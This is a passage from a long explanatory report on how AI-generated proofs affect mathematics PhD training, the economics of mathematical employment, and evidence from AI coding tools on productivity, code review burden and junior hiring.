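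In the survey, 76% expect tenure-track posts to become harder to get. But the example suggests that if most early-career mathematicians are less likely to stay, those who do should face less competition for jobs. The 76% could still be right if universities cut permanent posts, as several of them fear, or if AI makes it harder for good candidates to stand out.

Romero argues that discouraged students could end mathematics as a human pursuit, because those who leave will not train the next generation. This is unlikely in the near future, because there are so many candidates that universities could lose many postdocs and still fill their vacancies. But in the model, all candidates are equally good. If the people with the most talent or the best offers from AI companies leave first, departments could have as many professors as before and still do worse mathematics. One respondent expected that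 if AI solved all the concrete problems, mathematics would attract "a different crowd".

Changes in PhD admissions take years to affect the job market, whereas a postdoc's resignation affects it immediately. At the usual pace, a student who would have entered Dartmouth in 2027 would have looked for a postdoc in about 2033.

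## How graduate training would have to change

Universities that keep their PhD places still have to decide what to teach. A mathematics PhD has long depended on proving something new. AI can now often do this, so a finished thesis is weaker evidence that its author can do research. In autumn 2026 mathematicians proposed new ways to train and test students, and most of the proposals put more weight on live questioning. The rules departments had already adopted mainly covered AI-written text and the disclosure of AI use.

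### What the thesis problem taught

In *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) describe a typical five-year PhD. The student spends two years on courses, reading and exams, two years on one or a few research problems, and about nine months writing up the proof. The student then presents the thesis to examiners at the defence, which Kontorovich calls "a nice, easy talk" because the supervisor has already judged the work good enough.

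A student's first research problem is usually small. Suppose mathematicians know that a property holds for every network in which each point has three connections, and a supervisor asks whether it also holds for four. The student tries the old proof and finds the line where it fails. A repair seems to work for a week, until the student finds a network of 12 points where it fails too. After months of this, the student knows which networks cause trouble and which step of the old proof was crucial, and may then find a proof. Few people will ever need the theorem, but the student will use the lessons from the failed attempts to choose and work on the next problem.

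AI can give a student a proof without the failed attempts that usually come before one. It can also do the homework in the first two years and write the thesis in the final year. The defence is the hardest stage to hand over to AI, but it has usually been the least demanding.

A starter problem used to give the student both practice and a publishable result. If AI can solve the problem, the result loses much of its value, but the practice is still useful. Aougab (2026) writes in *Navigating the AI crisis* that practice in solving differential equations exactly was helpful, even though Aougab can't remember ever needing to do it for research. Similarly, nobody seriously proposed to stop teaching integrals once computers could do them. However, an integral takes minutes and a starter problem can take two years, so it is much harder to ask a student to solve one as an exercise, especially when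 someone else could use a chatbot to publish the answer first.

Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), written by a group of symplectic geometers, advises supervisors to consider whether AI could quickly solve a problem before assigning it, just as they would check the recent literature. The group expects thesis topics to become more open-ended. But beginners find it harder to tell whether they are making progress on an open-ended topic than on a small problem. Jacob Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that a conventional project might prepare them for a career that no longer exists.

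### The expertise difficulty

The people who check and direct AI today learned mathematics by doing the work that AI now does. Students who hand that work to AI may never learn to check the results. Koberda (2026) points out in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that almost anyone can get a subtly wrong argument from AI, but finding the mistake may take years of training.

Lean can reject a wrong proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, choose which approaches to pursue and recognise when a generalisation is artificial. Koberda calls this capacity "intellectual agency" and argues that it depends on technical skill that mathematicians have internalised.

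Kontorovich distinguishes productive offloading, which saves drudgery, from premature offloading, which hands over a task before the person has learned what the task would have taught. He tells students that a forklift is a good way to load a truck but a silly way to lift weights at the gym. A professor who has proved hundreds of inequalities loses little by letting AI prove the next one, but a first-year student who types the same prompt may lose the chance to learn how such proofs work.

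Kontorovich thinks students can easily tell which kind of offloading they are doing. Koberda doubts it, because recognising the difference may itself require training, and Kontorovich concedes the point. He has noticed that some of his students bring him arguments from AI and can't answer basic questions about them. Even before AI, students sometimes presented arguments they couldn't explain, but he thinks this may be more common now.

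AI might eventually also judge mathematics better than people do. Koberda accepts this possibility but, like Boaz Barak, still wants human experts so that people can keep control of the systems they rely on. He compares mathematicians to airline pilots, who still train to take over from the autopilot.

The damage from poor training would appear slowly. Someone who finished a PhD in 2025 could still be working in 2060, so universities could stop producing experts decades before the field ran out of them. Kontorovich expects departments that keep their programmes demanding to do visibly better, and others to copy them. Koberda replies that a few decades might be enough to break the tradition. According to Gamburd, Timothy Gowers similarly fears a mathematics with "no corresponding community of human experts".

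### Evidence on learning with AI

No published experiment seems to have measured how AI affects what mathematics PhD students learn. The closest large study in mathematics, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), involved nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues divided them into three groups for a series of practice sessions. One group had only its books and notes, another could also use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and the third had a version of GPT-4 that gave hints based on teachers' advice instead of full answers.

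| Group | Practice score, compared with books only | Later exam without AI, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The students who had the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less. This is troubling for PhD training because a student who feels productive has no reason to change habits.

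A well-designed AI tutor can improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues tested 194 Harvard physics students. Each student studied one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group problem-solving. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The teachers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time.

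Programmers are closer to PhD students in age and experience. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), asked 52 of them to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. People who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

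These results suggest that AI harms learning mainly when it supplies the answer to an exercise. All three studies lasted hours or weeks and used material that somebody already understood. They can't show how AI affects a student who spends two years on a question without a known answer, where persistence may matter more than any technique.

### What the proposals would measure and cost

*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (Glickenstein, 2026) proposes the smallest changes. Glickenstein, of the University of Arizona, would keep timed qualifying exams free of AI but give perhaps 20 to 30% of each exam to questions that test judgment. In one example, the candidate has to evaluate a student's claim that if a sequence of functions settles down at every point, and the areas under their graphs settle down too, then the whole graphs must settle down together.

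The claim that the graphs must settle down together if the areas under them do is false, and the functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on are a counterexample. Their values shrink to 0 for any *x* from 0 up to but not including 1, and stay at 1 when *x* = 1. The area under *x*ⁿ is 1/(*n* + 1), which also shrinks to 0. But the graphs do not settle down together. For example, *x*¹⁰⁰ is still about 0.9 at *x* = 0.999. Students must then give a nearby theorem that is true. One answer is the reverse statement, that if the graphs settle down together on a bounded interval, the areas must settle down too. AI could answer this question in seconds, so the exam measures judgment only if students can't use AI while taking it.

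Koberda proposes two modes of work throughout the PhD. In independent mode, students work without AI to develop or demonstrate a particular skill. In augmented mode, they may use AI aggressively. The thesis would still contain new mathematics, but it would also explain where the problem came from, which approaches failed, what other mathematicians should learn from the result and which tasks AI did. Examiners at the defence might change a hypothesis and ask what no longer holds, or ask the student to reconstruct part of the argument.

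Koberda and Kontorovich say in their joint conversation that they want students to practise this kind of questioning long before the defence. They suggest explaining theorems at a blackboard without notes, or trying to rebuild an argument alone a few days after AI explained it. Kontorovich opposes spending course time on how to prompt AI, which he thinks students will learn by themselves.

Etingof and Gerovitch propose AI-assisted research labs, where a group thinks together and carefully checks what AI produces. Math+AI @ Cornell, a lab at Cornell University, already has a similar structure, although its projects are mostly about AI itself. It says its groups have three to six people, from undergraduates to professors, with one to three mentors each. In a group, students have other people to argue with, rather than being left "one-on-one with the AI", as the symplectic geometers worry they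 will be.

The table below estimates costs for a department with 40 PhD students, eight of whom finish each year. The hours are assumptions, except for refereeing, which uses the earlier figure for the October manuscripts.

| Training or test | What it would measure | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-free exam with judgment questions | Command of basic material; ability to spot errors | Some extra time to write and mark questions | Says little about research |
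| One-hour oral exam twice a year, three examiners | Understanding under questioning | 240 examiner-hours a year | Can reward confidence and fluent speech |
| Two more hours at each defence, four examiners | Command of the thesis | 64 examiner-hours a year | Comes too late to repair poor training |
| AI-free research problem | Persistence and independent technique | About $50,000 per student if it adds six months | Nobody can police it at home |
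| Expository chapter | Ability to organise and explain a subject | Months of the student's time | AI can write it, so it needs a talk as well |
| Referee report | Ability to find errors and judge importance | About 20 hours, plus the supervisor's check | AI can write this too, and the manuscript may be confidential |
| Formalization project | Precision about definitions and hypotheses | A short Lean course, then weeks or months | AI can write the code |
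| AI research lab | Choosing questions and checking answers in a group | One to three mentors per group, plus computing | Hard to tell who contributed what |

The $50,000 comes from the Dartmouth professor's estimate that a five-year PhD costs $500,000. Oral exams look affordable by comparison, since each professor in a department of 20 would examine for 12 hours a year. Examiners would also need time to prepare, and the burden would be heavier in departments with fewer professors per student. Harvard CMSA, whose October summit called for graduate admissions to recognise work such as exposition and formalization, accepts that changes in evaluation may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

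Glickenstein borrows a distinction between two kinds of reform from the education researcher Thomas Corbin and colleagues. Some reforms, such as disclosure statements and AI logs, only tell students what to do. Others, such as closed exams and oral questioning, change the test so that it still works if students disobey.

Oral exams are open to the same biases as job interviews, so Koberda wants the defence to be one piece of evidence among several. A PhD programme can gather the other evidence more easily than a hiring committee, because it sees the same student for five years.

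Having students explain and referee AI's results could also turn them into cheap labour. A student who spends a year explaining an AI proof is working for AI in the sense used here, even if the explanation counts towards a degree. Students will learn more from this work if they choose a proof whose method might help with a question of their own than if a supervisor assigns them the next manuscript on a list.

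### When students should start using AI

Few people who write about PhD training argue either for banning AI or for having students use it fully from the start. Pavel Etingof comes close to the second view. In a guide for beginners that he wrote at MIT in May, he encourages them to make the most of AI to learn more mathematics, for example by asking it for sources and extra exercises. Students who will use AI throughout their careers have good reason to learn its weaknesses early. They may also need broader knowledge than their supervisors did, because AI draws on every field at once. The National Academies' *Mathematics Education in the Age of AI* (2026), from a workshop on teaching, adds that a ban will not work in practice.

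The case for excluding AI from early training starts from the expertise difficulty. Rivera (2026), in *Statement on AI usage for PhD students*, argues that mathematical maturity comes from struggling with problems alone, including the confusion and dead ends. Rivera, who teaches at Purdue University, still lets students use AI if they disclose it. MIT's *AI use*, a set of rules for school pupils doing research, is stricter. Pupils may not use AI to solve exercises their mentor has set, and they need permission to use it to outline proof ideas. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues wanted AI limited to professional academics and others who could use it responsibly.

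Other mathematicians reject the assumption that students will have to use AI. *Transforming Mathematics* (2026) calls the inevitability of current AI tools a myth. The symplectic geometers, by contrast, tell students that "ignoring AI is not an option", but they also tell supervisors not to force anyone to adopt it.

The experiments support basing limits on AI use more on the task than on the student's year. A first-year student can safely ask AI for another example or a practice problem, but should not ask it to do the homework. Even a fourth-year student may need to work without it when learning a new technique. Departments can enforce such limits in an exam room but not during two years of research. Students who do research without AI for a period would need a supervisor willing to explain a shorter publication list to hiring committees.

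### Rules already in force

Several departments have adopted rules, and Glickenstein summarises four of them:

- **Notre Dame's mathematics department** prohibits AI-generated content in comprehensive exams, theses and dissertations unless the student has approval and discloses it.
- **Oxford's Mathematical Institute** lets master's students use AI for tasks such as literature searches, grammar and help with code in their dissertations. It does not allow substantive AI-written text or undeclared AI-generated code.
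- **The mathematics department at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology** issued guidelines for students and teachers in 2026, to supplement the institute's general ones.
- **Northwestern's graduate mathematics courses** allow AI as a supplement, but students must write homework in their own words and check it themselves.

Some universities have rules on AI that apply to every subject. The University of Georgia forbids AI in theses unless the student's committee authorises it. The University of Bristol's *Guidance for PGR students on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) tools* bars research students from using AI to write any text in a thesis or annual progress report, on the grounds that a research degree tests whether they can write about their work in their own words.

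Rules about text protect a real skill, but a student can still take the idea of a proof from AI, write it up alone and learn little about finding proofs. Honest disclosure would reveal this, but unclear norms discourage it. Another survey respondent looked forward to a time when people would no longer have to use AI "shamefully" and alone.

Twenty-four mathematicians met at Harvard in September to write recommendations for PhD programmes. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) offers these as a starting point for each department's own discussions. By early December no department appeared to have announced a longer defence or a compulsory AI-free period of research. Students who started in autumn 2026 will defend in about 2031, so departments have time to redesign the defence, but these students are already doing the homework meant to prepare them for it.

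## When cheap proofs create work and when they remove it

Students who began a PhD in 2026 will be looking for permanent posts in the 2030s. The number of posts will depend partly on how employers respond when a machine makes part of a job much cheaper, a question economists have long studied in other trades. Employers may need fewer people, or they may want so much more of the product that they hire more.

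### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists often treat a job as a set of tasks, some of which machines can do. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) applies this idea to American work between 1960 and 1998. Computers replaced people in tasks that followed explicit rules and made people more productive at others, such as solving unfamiliar problems. Almost half of the resulting shift in demand towards graduates came from changes in tasks within the same occupations. The number of mathematicians could therefore stay the same even if their work changed completely.

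Very few computer technologies solved novel problems in 2003, when the three economists were writing. More do now, but it is still useful to think of a job as a bundle of tasks. A mathematician's bundle includes choosing questions, finding proofs, checking them, explaining them and teaching. AI simultaneously took over finding an approach, proving the lemmas and assembling them. This fits a pattern that *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes, in which AI tends to take over neighbouring steps in a process and employers combine the remaining steps into new jobs.

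It also matters whether AI takes the hard tasks or the easy ones. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over.

| Occupation | Tasks computers took over | Workers, 1980 to 2018 | Typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mostly the easier ones | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
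| Inventory clerks | Mostly the harder ones | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Accounting clerks were left with problems that fewer people could solve, so their pay rose and their numbers fell. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stacking, which almost anyone could do. Thompson told MIT Sloan that GPS had a similar effect on taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets used to set them apart. Their pay fell, and many more people became drivers.

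If finding proofs was the hardest part of a mathematician's job, more people will be able to do the rest for less money, as with the inventory clerks. If judging and explaining a proof takes as much training as finding one, mathematicians will be more like the accounting clerks. Research seems closer to the second case. Mitchell Taylor needed only about ten hours of Lean classes to check AI-generated formal versions of his papers, but he already knew the mathematics.

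The extra jobs are not guaranteed even if the work gets easier. *AI Exposure Scores* cites research on job advertisements in 39 countries, in which automation that lowered the expertise a job required predicted both job losses and stagnant pay. That evidence is weak because it covers so few countries. But Autor and Thompson's own model also assumes that demand responds strongly to price, and nobody knows whether it does for mathematics.

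### A worked example

In this invented example, a result takes 90 hours to find and 10 hours to check and explain, and a field produces 100 results a year, which takes 10,000 hours of work. AI then cuts the time to find a result to one hour, which a mathematician spends setting the problem and sorting through the output. Each result now takes 11 hours instead of 100.

If the research budget stays the same, it still pays for 10,000 hours and nobody loses a job. The field produces about 909 results a year, roughly nine times as many as before. But checking and explaining grow from 10% of the work to 91%, so mathematicians spend most of their time on proofs that AI produced, a change that doesn't appear in employment figures.

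The ten hours of work that AI did not shorten now limit the whole field. Even if finding a proof took no time, output could rise only tenfold. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same kind of limit across the economy, because computing keeps getting cheaper while checking depends on people's time.

The example also assumes that AI can do nearly all the work of finding a result, including coming up with any new definitions, which was the hard part of Bessis's most innovative preprint. If AI could replace only 30 of the 90 hours, again with an hour of supervision, each result would take 71 hours, and much less would change.

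### How demand changes the answer

A funder that can get a result for a ninth of the old price might change its budget. It might buy the same number of results and spend the savings on something else, or it might pay for research that used to be too expensive.

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand. A 1% fall in price leads people to buy about 0.5% more if the elasticity is 0.5, and about 1.5% more if it is 1.5. At an elasticity of 1, they spend the same total as before, as with the fixed budget in the example.

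In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) calculates employment by dividing the quantity demanded by output per worker. In the example, the price and the hours needed per result both fall to 0.11 of their old levels. With elasticity *e*, people want 0.11^(−*e*) times as many results, so employment changes by a factor of 0.11^(1−*e*).

| | Results a year | Total hours | Hours spent checking and explaining |
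|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| *e* = 0.5 | 302 | 3,300 | 3,000 |
| *e* = 1 | 909 | 10,000 | 9,100 |
| *e* = 1.5 | 2,741 | 30,200 | 27,400 |

Employment falls to a third of its old level in one case and triples in another, but the hours spent checking and explaining rise in both. So if more mathematicians are checking AI's proofs, we can't tell from that whether the profession is growing.

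Elasticity of demand can also change over time. Bessen reports that American cotton workers became nearly 30 times as productive during the nineteenth century, but people bought 100 times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. People will pay a lot for their first set of clothes, and they buy curtains once cloth is cheap. After that, a further fall in price barely increases demand. The broadwoven textile industry still employed over 300,000 American production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition accounts for some of the loss. An early boom in jobs explaining proofs could end similarly.

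The formula depends on the assumptions that funders receive the whole saving as a lower price, wages and incomes don't change, the elasticity stays the same throughout a ninefold fall in price, and computing is free.

The last assumption matters a great deal for expensive problems. At the earlier figure of $125,000 a year for a postdoc, an hour of work costs about $69, so 100 hours cost about $6,900 and 11 hours about $760. If each result also needs $100 of computing, people receive 88% of a fixed budget. If it needs $2,000, the figure Collas gives for each of OpenAI's August results, they receive 28%, and employment would fall by almost three-quarters even though the funder spent as much as before. Keeping the same number of people employed would require a demand elasticity of about 2.4.

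Mathematicians might also spend the hours they save on harder questions instead of producing eight more papers. If every project became nine times as ambitious, they would produce the same number of results in about the same number of hours as before.

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, looked for a similar effect in economics, where authors usually thank their research assistants by name. AI reduces the hours an assistant needs for a given analysis, but it may lead the economist to plan a larger study. Papers that disclosed AI use named an average of 0.55 more assistants than the same economist's papers that didn't. Papers without a disclosure named 0.83 on average. The difference came from papers that used AI for work such as coding and data, not from those that used it only for writing. This is some evidence that AI use is associated with larger projects, but economists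 may use AI more on projects that were already large. The acknowledgements also don't show how long each assistant worked.

### If AI checks and explains as well

Suppose six of the ten remaining hours go to checking and four to explaining. If autoformalization reduces the six to one hour for checking the statement, each result takes six hours in total. A fixed budget then pays for about 1,667 results a year, and explaining them is two-thirds of the work. As AI does more of the work, employment depends more on the elasticity of demand. Here, employment falls to about a quarter of its original level at an elasticity of 0.5 and quadruples at 1.5.

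Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. Checking proofs with Lean's kernel avoids this problem, because the kernel is not a language model. The problem remains when an AI checks whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, since an AI that misunderstands a definition might write the wrong statement and then approve it.

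AI may take over much of the explaining too. Mathematicians say chatbots sometimes explain papers better than the people who wrote them, according to *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026). Without the four hours of explaining, each result would take two hours of human work. If AI also chose the question and checked the statement, a result would take no human work, and more demand for results would create no jobs. Bessen's formula does not cover that case, because it applies to machines that make workers more productive without replacing them entirely.

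In this extreme case, which Koberda and Kontorovich call "Solved Axiom", AI alone can solve anything that a person and AI can solve together. Kontorovich doesn't expect this in the foreseeable future, but compares it with chess tournaments in which people and computers played as teams. Before long, a team tended to lose if the person overruled the computer.

Society might still want some mathematicians in case the machines fail. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a better automatic checker reduces the need for human experts only while it works. If the checker later fails, the experts available will be those who have kept their skills or learned them since. Etingof and Gerovitch similarly call mathematicians an "intellectual reserve".

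A reserve could be very small, however. If a country wanted 1,000 such experts and each worked for 35 years, it would need to train about 29 a year. American universities awarded 921 doctorates in mathematics itself in 2023–24. The experts could also stay in practice through exercises and simulated failures, without doing original research. The need for a reserve is therefore a good reason to preserve mathematical expertise, but it does little to justify keeping the profession at its present size.

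### What people want from pure mathematics

Unlike cotton cloth, most theorems in pure mathematics have no buyers and no price. Universities pay mathematicians' salaries but largely leave other mathematicians to judge what the work is worth, as Boaz Barak notes on the blog Windows on Theory. The people who supply theorems therefore help decide how many are worth having.

Universities and funders mostly want trained people, a living mathematical culture and the chance of a useful application, rather than theorems themselves. Tao argues that the goals of mathematics used to advance together, so progress on one could be used as a measure of progress on the rest. Solving a hard problem often produced a new technique and a student who had mastered it, so funders who paid for theorems got trained students too. AI can now prove a theorem without a student learning from the work, and making theorems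 cheaper doesn't reduce the cost of training someone for five years.

Demand for people trained in mathematics depends on what students and employers want. Collas recounts that in 2019 two Japanese ministries named the country's top three science priorities as "mathematics, mathematics, and mathematics", partly because companies competing in AI needed people who knew more mathematics. Collas also argues that a community can use other people's research only if some of its members do research themselves. That gives a country a reason to employ mathematicians even if it can download every theorem for free.

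Demand for theorems as part of culture is probably much less elastic, because readers have limited time. A number theorist who reads 50 papers a year won't start reading 450 just because papers become easier to produce. Too many results can also drive mathematicians away from a subject. Collas recalls that William Thurston proved so much about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the subject, although Thurston insisted that plenty was left to understand.

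Demand is most likely to be elastic in applications, where an engineer who would never have paid for 100 hours of a mathematician's time might pay for 11. But the engineer could also ask AI directly and hire a mathematician only if the answer needed an expert to check or interpret it.

### More mathematicians or fewer

Kontorovich expects much greater demand for mathematicians because there will be plenty of new mathematics to digest and combine, though he accepts that this depends on how demand responds as proofs become easier to produce. His more basic argument is that people will want to learn deep mathematics from other people. He cites the unpopularity of online schooling during the pandemic and the failure of mass online courses to replace ordinary ones. He also thinks that few subjects train the mind as well, and that mathematics could survive even if all outside funding for human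 research disappeared.

Koberda asks why people would choose mathematics if they could learn to think deeply in some other way. He also suggests that an AI could become better company than most human teachers. Kontorovich's evidence shows that many students dislike learning from a screen, but not that they need a teacher who does research.

The argument for expecting fewer mathematicians also starts from teaching. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (March 2026) wrote that mathematicians have jobs partly because some students enjoy the subject, but more importantly because engineering, business and computer science students need mathematics courses. He warns that if those courses don't train engineers to solve problems with AI, "engineering departments won't need our courses". He takes little comfort from the survival of professional chess, since schools don't make every child play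 chess for 13 years and few people can earn a living teaching it.

Avigad's concern could matter more than the elasticity of demand for theorems. In a hypothetical university system with 100 mathematics posts, 80 depend on teaching and 20 on research. Cutting research employment to a third would remove about 13 posts, while a one-quarter fall in demand for teaching would remove 20. But tripling research employment would add 40 posts, more than replacing the lost teaching posts. Avigad doesn't think decline is inevitable. He expects mathematics to be worth funding if it helps scientists and engineers use AI reliably.

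Over the next few years, AI will probably change what mathematicians do more than how many there are, because of fixed budgets and permanent contracts. After that, demand for theorems that nobody applies is more likely to have an elasticity below 1, because readers' time is limited. Research-only posts would then become scarcer, unless funders began paying for understanding directly. Teaching could still support a large profession, but many mathematicians would have less time for research.

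Several observations would help to show which case is right:

- **Spending on people.** If funders spend more on mathematicians' research time as results get cheaper, demand is elastic. Total research budgets could mislead, because computing might absorb the increase.
- **Pay and qualifications.** Rising pay and longer training would suggest that AI has left the expert work to people. Falling pay and easier entry would suggest the opposite.
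- **Use of the results.** If people cite, teach or apply a steady share of a rapidly growing number of proofs, they still want more of them. If most new proofs go unread, demand is close to its limit.
- **Course requirements.** Engineering and business schools could drop their mathematics courses or teach the material themselves, and enrolments would show this well before the number of professors fell.

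A fairer test of whether AI-generated proofs reduce work for mathematicians would compare employment in mathematics with employment in subjects that face the same budget cuts but where AI has changed research less. Falling employment in mathematics would not be enough evidence by itself, because governments were already cutting science budgets for other reasons.

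## What software engineering shows, and where the comparison fails

AI changed programming before it changed mathematics, so researchers have had several years to measure the results. Programmers who adopted AI wrote far more code but released only about 30% more software. At one company, code reviewers had twice as many changes to handle. Firms also hired fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, though economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. People who check and explain mathematical results can expect a similar burden to that of code reviewers. The employment figures are harder to apply to mathematicians, partly because far fewer customers pay for theorems than for software.

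### From suggested lines to finished changes

Suppose a programmer has to make a website's password-reset links expire after an hour. The programmer edits the project's files and saves related edits together as a commit. The programmer then opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main version. Every so often, the team packages the main version as a release for users.

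Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish three generations of AI tools for this work:

- Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, launched the first widely used version, Copilot, in June 2022.
- Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, write and edit whole files while the programmer watches and corrects them.
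- Autonomous agents take a written task, work alone and return a finished pull request.

A programmer who uses autocomplete still works out how to make the links expire, but one who uses an autonomous agent may write just two sentences of instructions. The programmer then has to judge the agent's result, for example by asking what happens to links that the website sent before the change.

Using autocomplete is working with AI in the sense used here. Supervising an autonomous agent mixes working with AI and working for it, because the programmer chooses what to build but spends most of the time checking. A colleague who has to review the agent's pull request is working for AI, because the colleague did not choose the task.

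Estimates of how much code AI writes vary widely because they count different things. In February, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, put Claude Code's share of all commits on GitHub at about 4%, which leaves out every other AI tool. Dubach, in a round-up of productivity research, gives 27% for production code, the code that runs in finished products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, according to the company's own labels. The company did not limit its programmers' AI spending, so its share is probably higher than most.

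The growth in the use of coding agents is clearer than its current level. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### How much more programmers produce

Early experiments produced conflicting results. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at three companies, in which a random selection of the 4,867 developers received AI autocomplete. Those with the tool completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster.

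METR's first trial is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025 METR began a second, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some developers refused to join rather than do half their tasks without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

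He and colleagues followed people for longer, studying 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of their company, which sells software to other businesses, set a goal to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The monthly average for active developers slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

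He and colleagues estimated AI's part in this by comparing each developer's output before and after they adopted AI with that of coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. By this estimate, AI increased output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so the researchers can't tell whether AI caused it. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

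The gains varied widely around these averages. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022. In older projects, the estimated gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from no gain.

Pull requests come in the middle of the process, and users never see them. Demirer and colleagues measured the later stages too, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used these tools. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools.

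| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. (This is a different quantity from the elasticity of demand discussed earlier.)

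A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what 0.25 implies. If *c* is the amount of code and *h* the human effort that turns it into a product, output is (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3). When both are 1, output is 1. With *h* fixed at 1, doubling *c* raises output by only 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

Customer demand may limit the benefit further. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps appeared after mid-2025, especially in Apple's and Chrome's stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four platforms, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be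 larger.

### Review and quality

At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 the company handled before, it later handled 310, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. People commented on 39% of pull requests at first and 21% later, which means the number without any human comment rose from 61 to about 245. People still reviewed more pull requests than before, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment.

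The company found no sudden drop in quality. A team can reverse a bad change with a pull request called a revert, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Bug fixes were also no more common after AI-written changes. But because output had grown so much, each developer still made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before. These figures also include only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so they leave out undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to modify in three years.

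Review also slowed. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other changes of similar size submitted by the same people. Dubach cites a much larger effect from data on more than 10,000 developers, where teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more pull requests but spent 91% longer on review.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports an October survey in which 77.8% of 239 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Many also complained about newcomers who submit AI-written code with little effort of their own. Annoyed reviewers may have been more likely to respond, but the result fits the company's records. Many open-source reviewers are volunteers, like the referees at mathematics journals, so people who save time with AI often shift work onto unpaid reviewers.

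### Junior developers

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by about 4%.

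Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude to do, and found that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly had AI do tasks for them, but not where they mostly used it to support their own work.

The 19% figure covers many occupations, including customer service, so it is not an estimate for programmers. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. AI may not account for all of that fall either.

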